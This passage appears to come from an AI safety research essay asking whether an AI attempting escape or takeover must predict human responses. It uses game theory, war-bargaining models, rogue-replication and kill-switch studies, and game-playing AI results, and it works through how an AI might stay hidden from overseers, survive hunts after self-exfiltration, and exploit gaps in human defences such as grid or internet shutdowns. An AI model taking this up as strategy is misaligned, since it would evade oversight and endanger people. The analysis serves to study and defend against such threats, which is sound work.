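The best argument against all four substitutes is that an AI could not tell beforehand whether it had enough of any of them, partly because defenders keep secrets. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 and did not announce it. Five days later an American aircraft picked up radioactive debris over the North Pacific, and on 23 September President Truman made the test public. An AI that avoided every safeguard it had read about might similarly trigger one that had been kept secret.

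Defenders can also unite unexpectedly. Winston Churchill had fiercely opposed communism for more than twenty years, but when Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, he promised British help that same evening. The League of Nations had taken 17 months to do much less in response to Japan's invasion of Manchuria. An AI trying to predict how governments would respond could find precedents for almost any response, and an attack on all of humanity would give old enemies a stronger reason to cooperate than they have ever had.

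Since an AI can't hold a practice war against humanity, it might try to simulate one. But the simulated people would behave as the AI expected, so the simulation would repeat the AI's mistakes. The AI could learn something from smaller incidents, such as those in the summer of 2026 that were detected slowly. People learn from those incidents too, and may have changed their defences by the time the AI acts.

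These are good reasons to think that predicting the human response would be difficult, but they don't show that an AI would have to predict it. An AI might be able to prepare for several possible responses without knowing which one would occur.

### Predicting one response or preparing for many

Military planners have long faced this choice. Haywood (1954) explained in *Military Decision and Game Theory* that American doctrine told commanders to plan around what an enemy could do rather than what they thought it intended to do. He used two battles from the Second World War to show how closely this resembled the mathematician John von Neumann's theory of games.

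In one of them, in early 1943, the American general George Kenney had to find a Japanese convoy on its way to New Guinea. The convoy could sail north or south of the island of New Britain, and Kenney could concentrate his search aircraft on only one route. The table gives the number of days of bombing he could expect.

| Kenney searches | Convoy sails north | Convoy sails south |
|---|---|---|
| North | 2 | 2 |
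| South | 1 | 3 |

Searching in the north gave him two days whichever way the convoy went, while searching in the south might have given him three, but only if the convoy went south. He searched in the north and found the convoy there. On this account, he did not need to guess which route the Japanese would take. Ravid (1990), in *Military Decision, Game Theory and Intelligence*, says that facts revealed long afterwards affect the central argument of Haywood's paper, so the example illustrates the reasoning better than it records how commanders decided.

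An AI planning a takeover would have the same two options. Write S(a, r) for the chance that plan a succeeds if people make response r. An AI that trusts its forecast can give each response a probability q(r) and choose the plan with the highest expected success:

choose a to maximise Σ q(r) × S(a, r), summing over all responses r

If it doesn't trust its forecast, it can list the responses it considers possible, call that list R, and choose the plan that does best in the worst case:

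choose a to maximise the smallest S(a, r) for any r in R

The second method does not use q, so it needs no forecast of which response people will choose, but it does need the list. The invented chances of success below show how much can go wrong when the method relies on that list.

| Plan | People stay divided | People unite | People cut the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Cautious | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

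Suppose the AI considers only the first two responses. The bold plan is better on average if people are less than 50% likely to unite. The cautious plan guarantees at least a 0.5 chance of winning only if people choose one of those two responses. If they instead shut down their own electricity grids, which the AI left off its list because doing so would hurt people so badly, the cautious plan's chance falls to 0.05.

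People might do this. Gruetzemacher's most extreme measures against a hostile AI include shutting down power supplies, and he accepts that people might have to tolerate catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. Whether they would go through with it depends on what they value and how frightened they are. An AI that dismissed the possibility would therefore be predicting people's behaviour, which its method was supposed to avoid. Cantwell (2003), in *Can Two Person Zero Sum Game Theory Improve Military Decision-Making*, found a similar difficulty when he tried to turn Haywood's idea into a procedure for the US Army. It is hard to reduce a complicated military situation to a table, though solving the table is easy.

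The best argument that an AI could do without prediction is that it could instead list everything people are physically able to do. It would need to know how many weapons, soldiers and power stations they had, but not when or why they would use them. This is still knowledge about the defenders, and some of it is secret, but collecting it is more like taking an inventory than predicting what people will decide.

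An AI that couldn't predict how people would respond would have to be strong enough to survive anything they might do, including nuclear war, the destruction of the world's data centres, and every government working together from the first day. If it understood people well, it could safely rule out some of these responses and win with less power. An AI could in principle become strong enough to win without predicting anyone, which counts against the claim that prediction is necessary. But becoming that strong would take longer, and people might discover the AI in the meantime.

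People can use the same method against an AI. Gruetzemacher argues that people don't have to outsmart a superintelligent system if they build their defences on physical and mathematical limits that it can't get around. Examples include energy supplies with shut-off controls that only a person can operate by hand, and hardware that won't run an autonomous machine without cryptographic authorisation. These defenders don't need to predict the AI's plan, although they might also overlook a possibility.

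### Secrecy

Starting the race between T_win and the human response at the AI's first visible act assumes that the AI has stayed hidden until then. To stay hidden, the AI has to know something about what people are looking for.

In December 1944 a German offensive in the Ardennes surprised the American army, even though the Allies had been reading many German coded messages. According to the history magazine HistoryNet, Hitler suspected that German security had been breached and took unprecedented steps to conceal the attack, though some signs of it still appeared in the messages. He did not know how the Allies were getting their information, but a vague suspicion about what they could learn helped him decide what to hide.

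Someone can deceive an observer without knowing that the observer exists. Erwin Rommel did not know that the British were reading German messages in North Africa, but some of his offensives still surprised them because he did not always follow the orders they had intercepted. An AI could hardly rely on that kind of luck for months.

An AI could instead try to hide from every possible observer by doing nothing suspicious. This might work while it was waiting, but at some point it would have to gather resources or allies, and its chance of being caught would then depend heavily on which activities people monitored. Even if it behaved well, developers might catch it by inspecting its internal workings, as they do with Agent-4 in *AI 2027*.

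Secrecy is therefore the part of a takeover where prediction is hardest to replace. It also requires only fairly modest predictive skill, because an AI's overseers may check much the same things every day. An AI could predict its overseers well enough to reach the point of attack and still lose because it misjudged how governments would respond.

### Deciding whether to fight

An AI that could win might still prefer a deal, since wars destroy things that both sides want. In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) asks when an AI and humanity would fight instead of bargaining. He considers AI systems that are roughly as powerful as people, have goals that conflict with theirs, and can reason strategically, which he defines as anticipating other agents' decisions and planning accordingly. He therefore assumes that these systems model their adversaries, and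 his argument is about what happens when that modeling goes wrong.

He uses a standard model from the study of war. Two sides want to divide a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, the war destroys a share d of the pot and the winner takes the rest. If the AI's chance of winning is p, then war is worth p(1 − d) to the AI and (1 − p)(1 − d) to people. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.2, each side expects 0.4 from a war. Any deal that gives the AI between 0.4 and 0.6 of the pot is then at least as good for both sides as fighting.

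Such deals can become impossible if the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose the AI thinks it has a 70% chance and people think it has only a 40% chance. The AI expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from a war, while people expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. These add up to 1.04, but there is only 1 to divide, so no division gives both sides as much as they expect from war. No deal is possible when the AI's estimate of its own chances exceeds people's estimate of them by more than d/(1 − d), which is 0.25 in this example. If war would be more destructive, the two sides could disagree more and still reach a deal.

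Goldstein expects disagreements of this kind to be unusually common between people and AI, because there has never been such a war to learn from, an AI's test scores do not show how likely it is to win, and both sides might bluff. He accepts that uncertainty alone would not cause a war, since both sides could be equally unsure and still agree on the odds. But they might analyse the same evidence very differently, and people might be overconfident because they could only imagine AI systems as docile.

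The AI's estimate of p, its chance of winning, depends on how it thinks people would fight, so it needs some model of them to decide well between fighting and accepting a deal. But an AI that was bad at predicting people would not necessarily be safer. If it underestimated their ability to cooperate, it would overestimate its chance of winning. It might then reject a deal that a better judge of people would have accepted, which would make it more likely to start a war, though also more likely to lose.

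Accurate prediction could also lead to war. Goldstein points out that if an AI is rapidly gaining power, people cannot trust it to keep a bargain once it is stronger. They may prefer to attack while they still can, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. An AI that predicted such an attack might strike first.

In two other models, the AI's foresight matters less. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that under current law, people and AI systems are probably in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice is to permanently disempower or destroy the other, whatever the other does. If so, an AI could decide to attack without predicting how people would respond, but it would still have to work out how to win. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a game in which people choose between trusting an AI and acting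 first against it. If the AI would gain by betraying their trust, conflict is the only equilibrium, because people anticipate the betrayal.

Both papers treat humanity as a single player that makes one choice. A real AI would face companies, agencies and governments that disagreed with each other, and its chance of winning would depend on how quickly they reached agreement. Goldstein's model does not cover an AI so strong that this wouldn't matter, a case he compares to people stepping on ant-hills, where there is nothing to bargain over. His argument applies to AI systems strong enough to fight but not to be sure of winning. Misjudging the human response could determine both whether such a system attacks and whether it loses.

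## Must an escaped AI predict how it will be hunted?

An AI that had copied itself out of its developer's control would not yet have taken over anything. Its goal might be only to finish a task on its new computers, or it might be to keep running for years or to grow until it could threaten a takeover. To get out, it has to deal with one company's security staff. To survive, it has to deal with whoever comes looking for it, and to grow, with everyone who would object to its becoming more powerful.

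*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, 2024) describes how AI agents might get outside human control, acquire money and computers, run more copies of themselves, and spread across hidden clusters of machines so that people can't shut them all down. METR found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale, and it doubted that the authorities could shut down the hidden clusters. Its researchers disagreed about how much the threat mattered.

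METR has since concluded that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them robust. This doesn't settle the question METR raised in 2024, because a company can switch off its own machines once it knows what is running on them. An AI that has escaped to outside machines is harder to shut down, but it also has to find and pay for its own computers.

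### Getting out

An AI may not need to predict anyone's behavior to escape. If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy anywhere, and a thief who steals the weights can do the same. The AI has to predict its overseers only if it escapes by its own efforts while they try to contain it, and even then they are a small group.

An AI might also escape without a plan. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* traces the motive for rogue deployments to training, where developers reward models for very aggressively convincing people that they have solved a problem. A model trained this way might take extra computing power just to finish a difficult assignment. It would have no reason to think about who might hunt for it, and it would probably be easy to catch.

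An AI that wanted to stay free would be most vulnerable just after it escaped. Gruetzemacher calls this period the *self-exfiltration window*. The AI is capable and independent, but it still relies on a few computers that people can identify, and it has no copies elsewhere. The window's length depends on how quickly the developer notices and whom it calls. An AI that misjudged this could be shut down within an afternoon, or it could survive by luck because the company took weeks to notice.

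### Surviving

Once copies have spread widely, they can survive without being clever. Conficker, a self-copying computer program, or worm, appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of computers. Early the next year, Microsoft and other organisations formed a group to fight it. The group largely stopped the worm's authors from using the infected machines, but two years later millions of computers still carried it because many owners had never cleaned them. The worm's authors had adapted it to some of the early defences, but the program itself could not reason about the people hunting it.

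A large AI model is much harder to hide than a computer worm because it needs powerful chips and a lot of electricity. But Gruetzemacher describes a similar danger from a swarm of AI agents with modest abilities, spread across cloud services and personal devices. People would struggle to remove them all.

Suppose defenders have a 95% chance of finding each of 50 hidden groups of copies (both figures are invented). If those chances are independent, the defenders have only about an 8% chance of finding every group, because 0.95^50 is about 0.08. The AI wouldn't need to know which groups they would miss. However, copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so a clue that exposes one group may expose the others. In the extreme case where finding one group means finding them all, the defenders' chance of finding all 50 is 95%.

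Trial and error could also replace foresight. If the copies differ, people will catch the conspicuous ones first, and the survivors will be those that happened to be harder to find. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics this way, without any foresight. This only works if people catch the copies slowly enough for the population to adapt.

Earning money may be a more serious problem for an escaped AI than being hunted. Human businesses would be selling AI labour too, and competition would push its price down towards the cost of the computers. If an hour of computing costs $2 and legitimate firms sell the resulting work for $2.10, an escaped AI that spends $2.50 because it is in hiding will lose 40 cents an hour. It could steal instead, but its victims would probably report the thefts to the police.

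A small group of copies could therefore survive with little understanding of people, provided it could cover its costs and nobody searched hard for it. A determined search would make survival harder, but METR's doubts about shutting down hidden clusters still seem reasonable, because insurgent groups and criminal hacking networks have often survived for years against governments that badly wanted to destroy them.

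### What the hunters could do

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so unplugging one machine would not shut them down. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI overhauled its response system, and it now aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". These procedures might stop an AI that was still on OpenAI's machines, but they would do much less to stop one that had already left.

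*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assesses three emergency measures for the worst case, in which an AI is spreading around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. Vermeer looks for measures with global reach that the United States might be able to take quickly and alone. The table lists these three alongside two measures from Gruetzemacher's framework.

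| Measure | Effect on the AI | Cost to people | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off particular data centres | Stops the copies there | Customers lose service | Copies may be running elsewhere |
| Release a counter-AI | Takes computing power from the AI, or finds and deletes it | Another powerful program loose on the world's computers | Nobody has built one, and people might lose control of it |
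| Shut down much of the internet | Slows its spread and separates its copies | Severe disruption to banks, emergency services and factories | Contains the AI without removing it |
| Shut down electricity grids | Denies it power | Shortages of food, water and medical care, perhaps for billions of people | People may need the power to fight back |
| Set off nuclear weapons in space | Damages electronics and power lines | The loss of much of the same infrastructure, and perhaps a nuclear war | Nobody knows how much equipment would survive |

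The last measure would use an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that induces damaging voltages in wires and circuits. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong enough pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and a tenth of the world's land about 150. Buildings would protect some of the equipment inside them. A windowless building with metal walls cuts the pulse's strength tenfold, and large data centres may be similarly shielded.

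Shutting down the internet is less destructive but difficult to do thoroughly. People could disable the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers, nine of them headquartered in the United States. Other computers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. The directory exists mainly for human convenience, so losing it might hurt people more than the AI. Vermeer thinks people could disrupt most internet traffic by disabling 10 to 20 of the largest exchange points, where networks connect to each other, together with important groups of undersea cables. Other connections would still work, and people would have to organise the rest of the hunt without much of the internet.

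A counter-AI could be more precise. It might compete with the rogue AI for computing power, or hunt down its copies and delete them. Gruetzemacher warns that a hunter would probably need as much freedom to act as the AI it was chasing. He thinks a hunter would be more useful for deleting remaining copies after people had contained the rogue AI than for stopping it.

Vermeer concludes that none of his three options is likely to be reliable, and that governments need to plan together before a crisis. This is partly because the measures need more cooperation than they first seem to. For example, the United States could launch the nuclear weapons alone, but without warning and a convincing explanation, the launch would look to other countries like the start of a nuclear attack. Many of the companies that carry the internet's main traffic are also outside US control.

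### Why expensive measures are hard to predict

A government deciding whether to use one of these measures has to weigh the damage it would do against the damage it might prevent. Suppose leaders think there is a chance p that the AI will cause a catastrophe with a cost of L. A measure that costs C would remove a share e of that risk. If they care only about expected harm, they should use the measure when

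p > C / (e × L)

Let L be 1,000 invented units and e be 0.5. Switching off one data centre does 1 unit of harm, so leaders should do it if they think the chance of catastrophe is above 0.2%. Shutting down much of the internet does 100 units of harm, which raises the threshold to 20%. A nuclear pulse that does 400 units of harm is worth using only if they think the chance is above 80%.

An AI could safely predict that people would switch off the data centre, because almost any worried official would agree to it. An internet shutdown would be much harder to predict. It might depend on whether a president put the chance of catastrophe at 15% or 25%, and the president might not have an estimate until someone asked for one. Leaders would also disagree about the other numbers in the formula. Vermeer says nobody can find out how well a nuclear pulse would work without setting one off, so even an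 AI that could read every official's mind would find only guesses about e.

They might be asking different questions. Gruetzemacher suggests taking a severe measure once the damage from the incident roughly equals the damage the measure would do. If leaders counted only the damage so far, an AI that gathered strength without harming anyone would never cross that threshold. If they counted the damage it might do later, they could act while it still seemed harmless. In its war game, RAND told the players that rogue AI agents were undermining economies and armies "without known motives". Players who made different guesses about those motives could reasonably have recommended very different responses.

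An escaped AI might not get a gradual warning before the human response widened. Gruetzemacher expects the response to jump suddenly from action at a single data centre to much wider restrictions, because an AI that people could not stop at one site would probably be running at many. The AI might see a few local shutdowns, conclude that people were unwilling to do more, and then lose most of its computers in a day.

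People could make severe measures more likely by making them less harmful. Emergency food supplies and spare power equipment would lower C, and a country's leaders would then need less convincing. Gruetzemacher argues that such preparations could deter an AI, because they make the threat of a shutdown credible and a takeover harder to plan. But he also notes that an AI expecting its developer to replace it soon might take large risks, since it would expect to be shut down regardless.

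An AI that could read officials' messages could avoid much of this guesswork, because it would often learn what they had decided without having to predict it. Secure communications would therefore force the AI to prepare for several possible responses. But even an AI that could read every message would not know about decisions that nobody had made yet.

### Growing

Some AI safety researchers doubt that escaped copies of an AI could take over, even though they accept that the copies might be almost impossible to eradicate. An escaped AI would have to evade people hunting it while improving as quickly as companies that were using far more computing power to build better models. Acquiring more computers to catch up would cost more money and attract more attention. Companies would also be giving important work to many other AI systems that they ran legally, and a hostile AI among those could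 do more damage with less effort.

Hunters don't have to find every copy to stop a population from growing. If the number of copies would grow by a share g each month without interference, and people find and shut down a share s, then

next month's copies = this month's copies × (1 + g) × (1 − s)

In an invented example where an escaped AI's population grows by 20% a month and loses 5%, 1,000 copies become about 4,800 in a year. If their success alarms people enough to raise the losses to 30%, 1,000 copies shrink to about 120. An AI could therefore survive a year of intense pursuit and still be further from a takeover than when it started. At this rate of growth, the population stops increasing once people find about 17% of it each month. To keep growing, the AI has to copy itself faster or keep people from searching that hard, and the second requires knowing what would alarm them.

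There are reasonable replies to this argument, but they all depend on the companies' security or on people's willingness to act. The escaped AI might steal improved models from the companies instead of developing its own. It might gain on the companies if they paused their work for safety reasons, since it would have no reason to pause. People might also fail to organise a serious hunt, particularly if they were busy with other AI problems or thought of the escaped copies as a nuisance like spam. An AI that planned to grow in one of these ways would be relying on a prediction about its opponents, even if it hadn't thought about them carefully.

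An escaped AI might grow more easily in the open. A business owner who made money from it could rent computers legally and defend the arrangement to the authorities. The AI would then have to understand one person well instead of hiding from everybody. But it would still have to avoid alarming the owner, who could switch it off, and a very large business would attract regulators and rivals.

A superintelligent AI might be able to do all this anyway. To grow to a dangerous size, an AI closer to human ability seems to need a good sense of when firms and governments would start acting together, and of how much damage they would accept to stop it. One prediction made on the day it escaped would not be enough, because people's attitude to the AI would change as it grew.

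Escape is a worse plan for a hostile AI than it first appears, because leaving shows people that something is wrong and cuts the AI off from its developer's computers, which are among the best in the world. The AIs that do escape may therefore include many that are bad at predicting people, and some that have little to lose because they expect their developers to replace them soon.

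## Is predicting opponents a different skill from planning far ahead?

An AI might be excellent at planning far ahead and still misjudge the people hunting it after an escape. The likelihood of this depends on how closely the two skills are linked. The best evidence comes from game-playing programs, because researchers can keep a program's ability to look ahead roughly fixed while changing what it expects of the other players. Most of these experiments took place between 2017 and 2024 and used programs that could play only one game, so they help show how the skills relate but are weak evidence of what current AI systems can do.

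### Two players

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player wins exactly what the other loses. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain if only they switch strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, with equal probability for each option. Anyone who does this breaks even on average against any opponent, including one who knows the strategy.

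Every finite two-player zero-sum game has a strategy like this. Let u(s, t) be the first player's average winnings when she plays strategy s and her opponent plays t. An equilibrium strategy s* guarantees that

u(s*, t) ≥ v for every t

where v, the value of the game, is what she wins on average if both players use equilibrium strategies. Her opponent might be brilliant, foolish or bizarre, and she doesn't need to know which. She only needs to calculate s*, so in these games search can replace prediction.

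Prediction can still help. Against someone who always plays rock, the equilibrium player wins only as often as they lose, while a player who noticed the habit would win every round. But equilibrium play lets even a player who can't predict anyone avoid losing on average.

Libratus, a program for two-player poker, beat some of the world's best players without learning from how people play. In 2017 it played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals over 20 days and beat all four. It won an average of 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, a big blind being a forced bet that sets the stakes. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* explains that Libratus computed a rough strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint, and then filled in the details. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where they developed it, its techniques use no human data.

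### Three or more players

In a game with more players, an equilibrium still means that nobody gains by changing strategy alone, but it no longer protects a player who sticks to it when others abandon it.

*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) illustrates this with a game called Offense-Defense. Player A can relax or defend, while B and C can each attack A or attack each other. Suppose A relaxes while B and C attack each other. Their attacks cancel out, and everyone scores 0. If B alone switches to attacking A, B takes a point from A but loses a point to C, who is still attacking B. The same is true for C, so neither gains by switching alone, and this is an equilibrium. But if B and C both attack A, they gain a point each and A loses two.

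A could have avoided this by defending, which requires no sacrifice in this game. Preparing for the worst usually requires a large one, as it would for an AI that had to survive anything people might do. If A can't defend all the time, it needs to know whether B and C are about to make peace, and it can't learn that by calculating the equilibrium. An AI that attempted a takeover while two governments were opposing each other would be in A's position.

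Players can also fail to coordinate even if each calculates an equilibrium correctly. In one game, several people each try to stand as far as possible from the others around a ring. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. *A Survey on Game Theory Optimal Poker* (2024) notes that players who calculate their positions separately are unlikely to end up evenly spaced. To do well, they have to guess which equilibrium the others will choose.

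More calculation can even make a player easier to beat. Many poker programs start with a precomputed strategy and improve it during play by recalculating the part of the game they have reached. In two-player zero-sum games, this can be done without ever giving an opponent more to exploit. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (Li and Huang, 2026) reports that no such guarantee existed for three or more players acting independently. The paper tested recalculation on two very small three-player poker games. Without a safety check, recalculating noticeably increased the largest gain any one player could get by switching strategy in 80% of cases in one game and 12% in the other. A standard method borrowed from two-player poker still did so in 29% and 2% of cases.

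Li and Huang then proved that the increase can't exceed the sum of four quantities:

- the value that the blueprint promised the player but did not deliver
- the error in the new calculation
- the amount by which the players' total winnings can change
- what each opponent could gain by replying as well as possible

A program can work out this limit after each recalculation and keep its old strategy if the limit is too high. In the paper's tests, this check rejected every harmful change. But the limit only measures what one player could gain by switching alone, so the check would not protect A if B and C turned on A together.

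### Why poker is an exception

Multiplayer poker was much easier than this theory might suggest. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* describes Pluribus, a program that learned six-player poker by playing against five copies of itself. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* reports that it then played 10,000 hands over 12 days, each against five professionals drawn from a group of 15 who had all won at least $1 million in tournaments. Pluribus won money, though at a lower rate than Libratus. It recalculated its strategy during play without any guarantee that this was safe.

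Other researchers have also found that equilibrium strategies can work well with more than two players. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) reports this result for a three-player game but notes that such strategies have no worst-case guarantee.

MacQueen and Wright offer a likely explanation: their experiments on a small version of poker suggest that the strategies programs learn there nearly divide the game into separate two-player contests. A player whose strategy is close to an equilibrium in each of those contests is much less vulnerable to changes in the others' behaviour. Poker's rules also forbid players from working together. A takeover attempt would be very different, because the defenders would have strong reasons to cooperate.

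### Diplomacy

Alliances matter far more in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. A player wins outright by holding 18 of the map's 34 supply centres. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly. The experiments here used "no-press" Diplomacy, in which players can't talk and must work out each other's intentions from their moves.

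Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA entirely by *self-play*, or playing against copies of itself. They first tested the method on a two-player version of Diplomacy. DORA averaged a score of 78% over 26 games against top human players, who were allowed unlimited practice against it beforehand.

The same method did much worse in the seven-player game, where an equal share of the points would be about 14.3%. DORA scored 11% against six copies of SearchBot, an older program that had learned from human games. One SearchBot scored only 1.1% against six copies of DORA. DORA was therefore very strong among players like itself but slightly below average among players who behaved more like people.

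DORA had trouble with another version of itself as well as with human habits. Bakhtin and colleagues trained it again from a different random starting point, and each version scored only 3% to 8% against six copies of the other. The two versions had apparently learned different conventions for working together, even though they were trained the same way. Being skilled at the game did not enable either version to predict which conventions the other would follow.

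A year later, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, tried to solve this problem with a program called Diplodocus. It also learned by self-play, but training penalised it for departing from a model that imitated human players. The program tried to maximise

expected score − λ × D

where D measures how far its strategy is from the human imitation, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A large λ makes the program imitate people, while a small one lets it play whatever it thinks will score best. Diplodocus assumes that the other players have a range of values of λ, then chooses its own moves with a very small one. It therefore expects its opponents to play much like people, without being held to human play itself.

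The researchers tested four programs in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that one player was a program but not which one.

| Program | How it learned | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a penalty for straying from human play | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a wider range that included a weaker penalty | 26% |
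| BRBot | By finding good replies to imitations of human players | 23% |
| DORA | Self-play alone | 13% |

Each program played 50 games, and the standard errors of 3 or 4 percentage points are too large to show that Diplodocus was better than BRBot or than the best people. But the stronger version of Diplodocus beat DORA by 14 points, nearly three times the standard error of the difference. The contractor running the tournament ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

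The comparison between DORA and Diplodocus is some of the best evidence that an AI can get better at predicting opponents without planning further ahead. Both searched only one turn ahead, but Diplodocus had learned to expect different behaviour from the other players, and this roughly doubled its score.

A program can also get worse at prediction as it trains. Bakhtin and colleagues found that programs without the penalty played less and less like humans during self-play. One of these had started from a model of human play, but that was not enough to keep it good at playing with people. It later scored only 15% in a mixed group of programs, compared with 28% and 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus.

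The penalty may also have helped, however, by making Diplodocus easier for people to understand and therefore to cooperate with. All three experts who reviewed the games, without knowing which program was which, chose a version of Diplodocus as the one they would most like to work with. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of predicting people from the benefit of being predictable to them. An AI that needed human allies would want both, but one trying to stay hidden would mainly need to predict people.

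Later in 2022, Meta's CICERO used a similar approach in full Diplomacy, which is much closer to real politics because players negotiate in ordinary language. CICERO had to choose moves that fitted what it and the other players had said to each other.

### Go

Predicting the opponent should matter least in Go, a two-player zero-sum game with no hidden information. In such games, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player a minimum expected result whatever the opponent does. But nobody can calculate an equilibrium strategy for a game as large as Go, and programs that learn by self-play can only approximate one.

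In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, by training an adversary solely to beat it. The adversary could query KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's moves, and it trained against a frozen copy that did not learn from its losses.

The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a setting where KataGo was much stronger than any person, yet it lost to human amateurs. It had learned to create a type of position that KataGo badly misjudged. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often didn't drop until one move before the disaster. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games and used it to win over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

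Looking further ahead helped KataGo, but it still lost most of its games to the adversary. With 4,096 visits (roughly the number of positions it examines before each move), it lost 97% of its games. With 10 million, which could take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, it lost 72% of 50 games. The adversary used only 600 visits and gained nothing from using more.

A better model of the opponent sometimes made much more difference. An earlier adversary won only 15% of its games against KataGo at 8 visits when it assumed that KataGo played without searching ahead, but 88% when it simulated KataGo's search accurately. The accurate simulation needed far more computing power, so the comparison isn't perfectly fair. It also gave no advantage at low settings to the later adversary, which was already winning almost every game.

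Defending KataGo against known attacks was fairly easy, but new attacks kept working. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer added examples of the original attack to its training. The improved program resisted that attack, but a new adversary beat it in 91% of games at 512 visits.
- The researchers put another version through nine rounds of training against increasingly capable attackers. It learned to beat the earlier attackers, yet a new one won 81% of games at 512 visits. That attacker's success fell to 4% when the program used 4,096 visits.
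- They also built a program with a different kind of neural network. It lost 78% of its games to an adversary even at 65,536 visits.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play leaves gaps in a program's training, because a program that only plays an opponent with its own strength and way of thinking may never explore positions that a different opponent would create. An AI that rehearsed a takeover only against simulated people would have the same weakness.

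Go is weaker evidence about opponent prediction than Diplomacy. KataGo mainly misjudged positions on the board, and perfectly predicting its opponent's next move might not have corrected that. The adversary that beat it also needed a huge number of practice games against a frozen copy of KataGo. Developers can test their own AI this way because they can run frozen copies of it as often as they like, but an AI has no such copy of human institutions to practise on.

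### How often does anyone see the plan?

The value of prediction also depends on how visible a plan is. Suppose an AI's plan has ten steps (the figures here are all invented). The AI carries out each step correctly with probability 0.98, and people detect each step with probability 0.10. Whenever they detect one, they respond. If the AI hasn't anticipated the response, the plan ends. If it has, the plan continues. The chance of success is then

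P = [a × (1 − d × (1 − f))]^10

where a is the chance of carrying out a step correctly, d is the chance of detection, and f is the share of responses that the AI anticipates. If it anticipates none of them, P = (0.98 × 0.90)^10, or about 28%.

The table compares two ways to improve this: making fewer mistakes and anticipating 80% of the responses. It also shows what happens if people detect only one step in 200.

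| | 10% chance of detection per step | 0.5% chance of detection per step |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 28% | 78% |
| Execution improves from 0.98 to 0.99 | 32% | 86% |
| The AI anticipates 80% of responses | 67% | 81% |

Better prediction and better execution are equally valuable when people have about a 1.3% chance of detecting the plan at each step. Prediction is the limiting skill when detection is more likely than that, and execution is when it is less likely.

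The comparison is more even if the AI anticipates half the responses instead of 80%, so that each improvement halves one kind of failure. The AI's chance of success with prediction would then be 49% with frequent detection and 80% with rare detection. Prediction would still help more than reducing errors in the first case and less in the second. The two improvements would be equal at a 2% chance of detection, where people are as likely to notice a step as the AI is to get it wrong.

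These calculations assume that mistakes and detections are independent of each other and across steps, that every mistake makes the plan fail, and that an anticipated response does the plan no harm. Real plans would probably violate all of these assumptions.

Detections might cluster because people are either watching or not. Suppose people are equally likely to detect 20% of steps or none. The average is still 10%, but the AI's basic chance of success rises from 28% to 45% because half the time people detect nothing. Better execution raises it to 50% and better prediction to 68%. Prediction still helps more, but its advantage is smaller than without clustering.

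People would also become more alert after noticing something, even if the AI had expected their first response, so avoiding a response is more useful to the AI than foreseeing it. If one detection raises the chance of detecting each later step to 50%, an AI that anticipates 80% of responses succeeds 54% of the time instead of 67%.

A coordinated response would be harder to anticipate than the example suggests. If three organisations respond together and the AI must predict all of them correctly, with an 80% chance of being right about each, its chance of being right about all three is only 51%, assuming its errors are independent. Its chance of completing its plan falls from 67% to about 50%. However, if the organisations closely followed a published plan, predicting one might be enough to predict the others.

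Mistakes can also lead to detection. If halving the AI's mistakes also halved the chance that people noticed each step, better execution alone would raise its chance of success from 28% to 54%. But if the AI could repair its mistakes, perfect execution would matter less, and human responses would make up a larger share of the remaining risk to its plan.

Finally, planning is a different skill from execution. The example assumes ten steps, but a better planner might find a route with only five. If each step had a 10% chance of detection, the shorter route would raise the chance of success from 28% to 53%, a much larger gain than from better execution but a smaller one than from anticipating 80% of responses. If the chance of detection were 0.5% per step, the shorter route would raise the chance of success from 78% to 88%, a larger gain than from either of the other improvements.

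### The case against separating them

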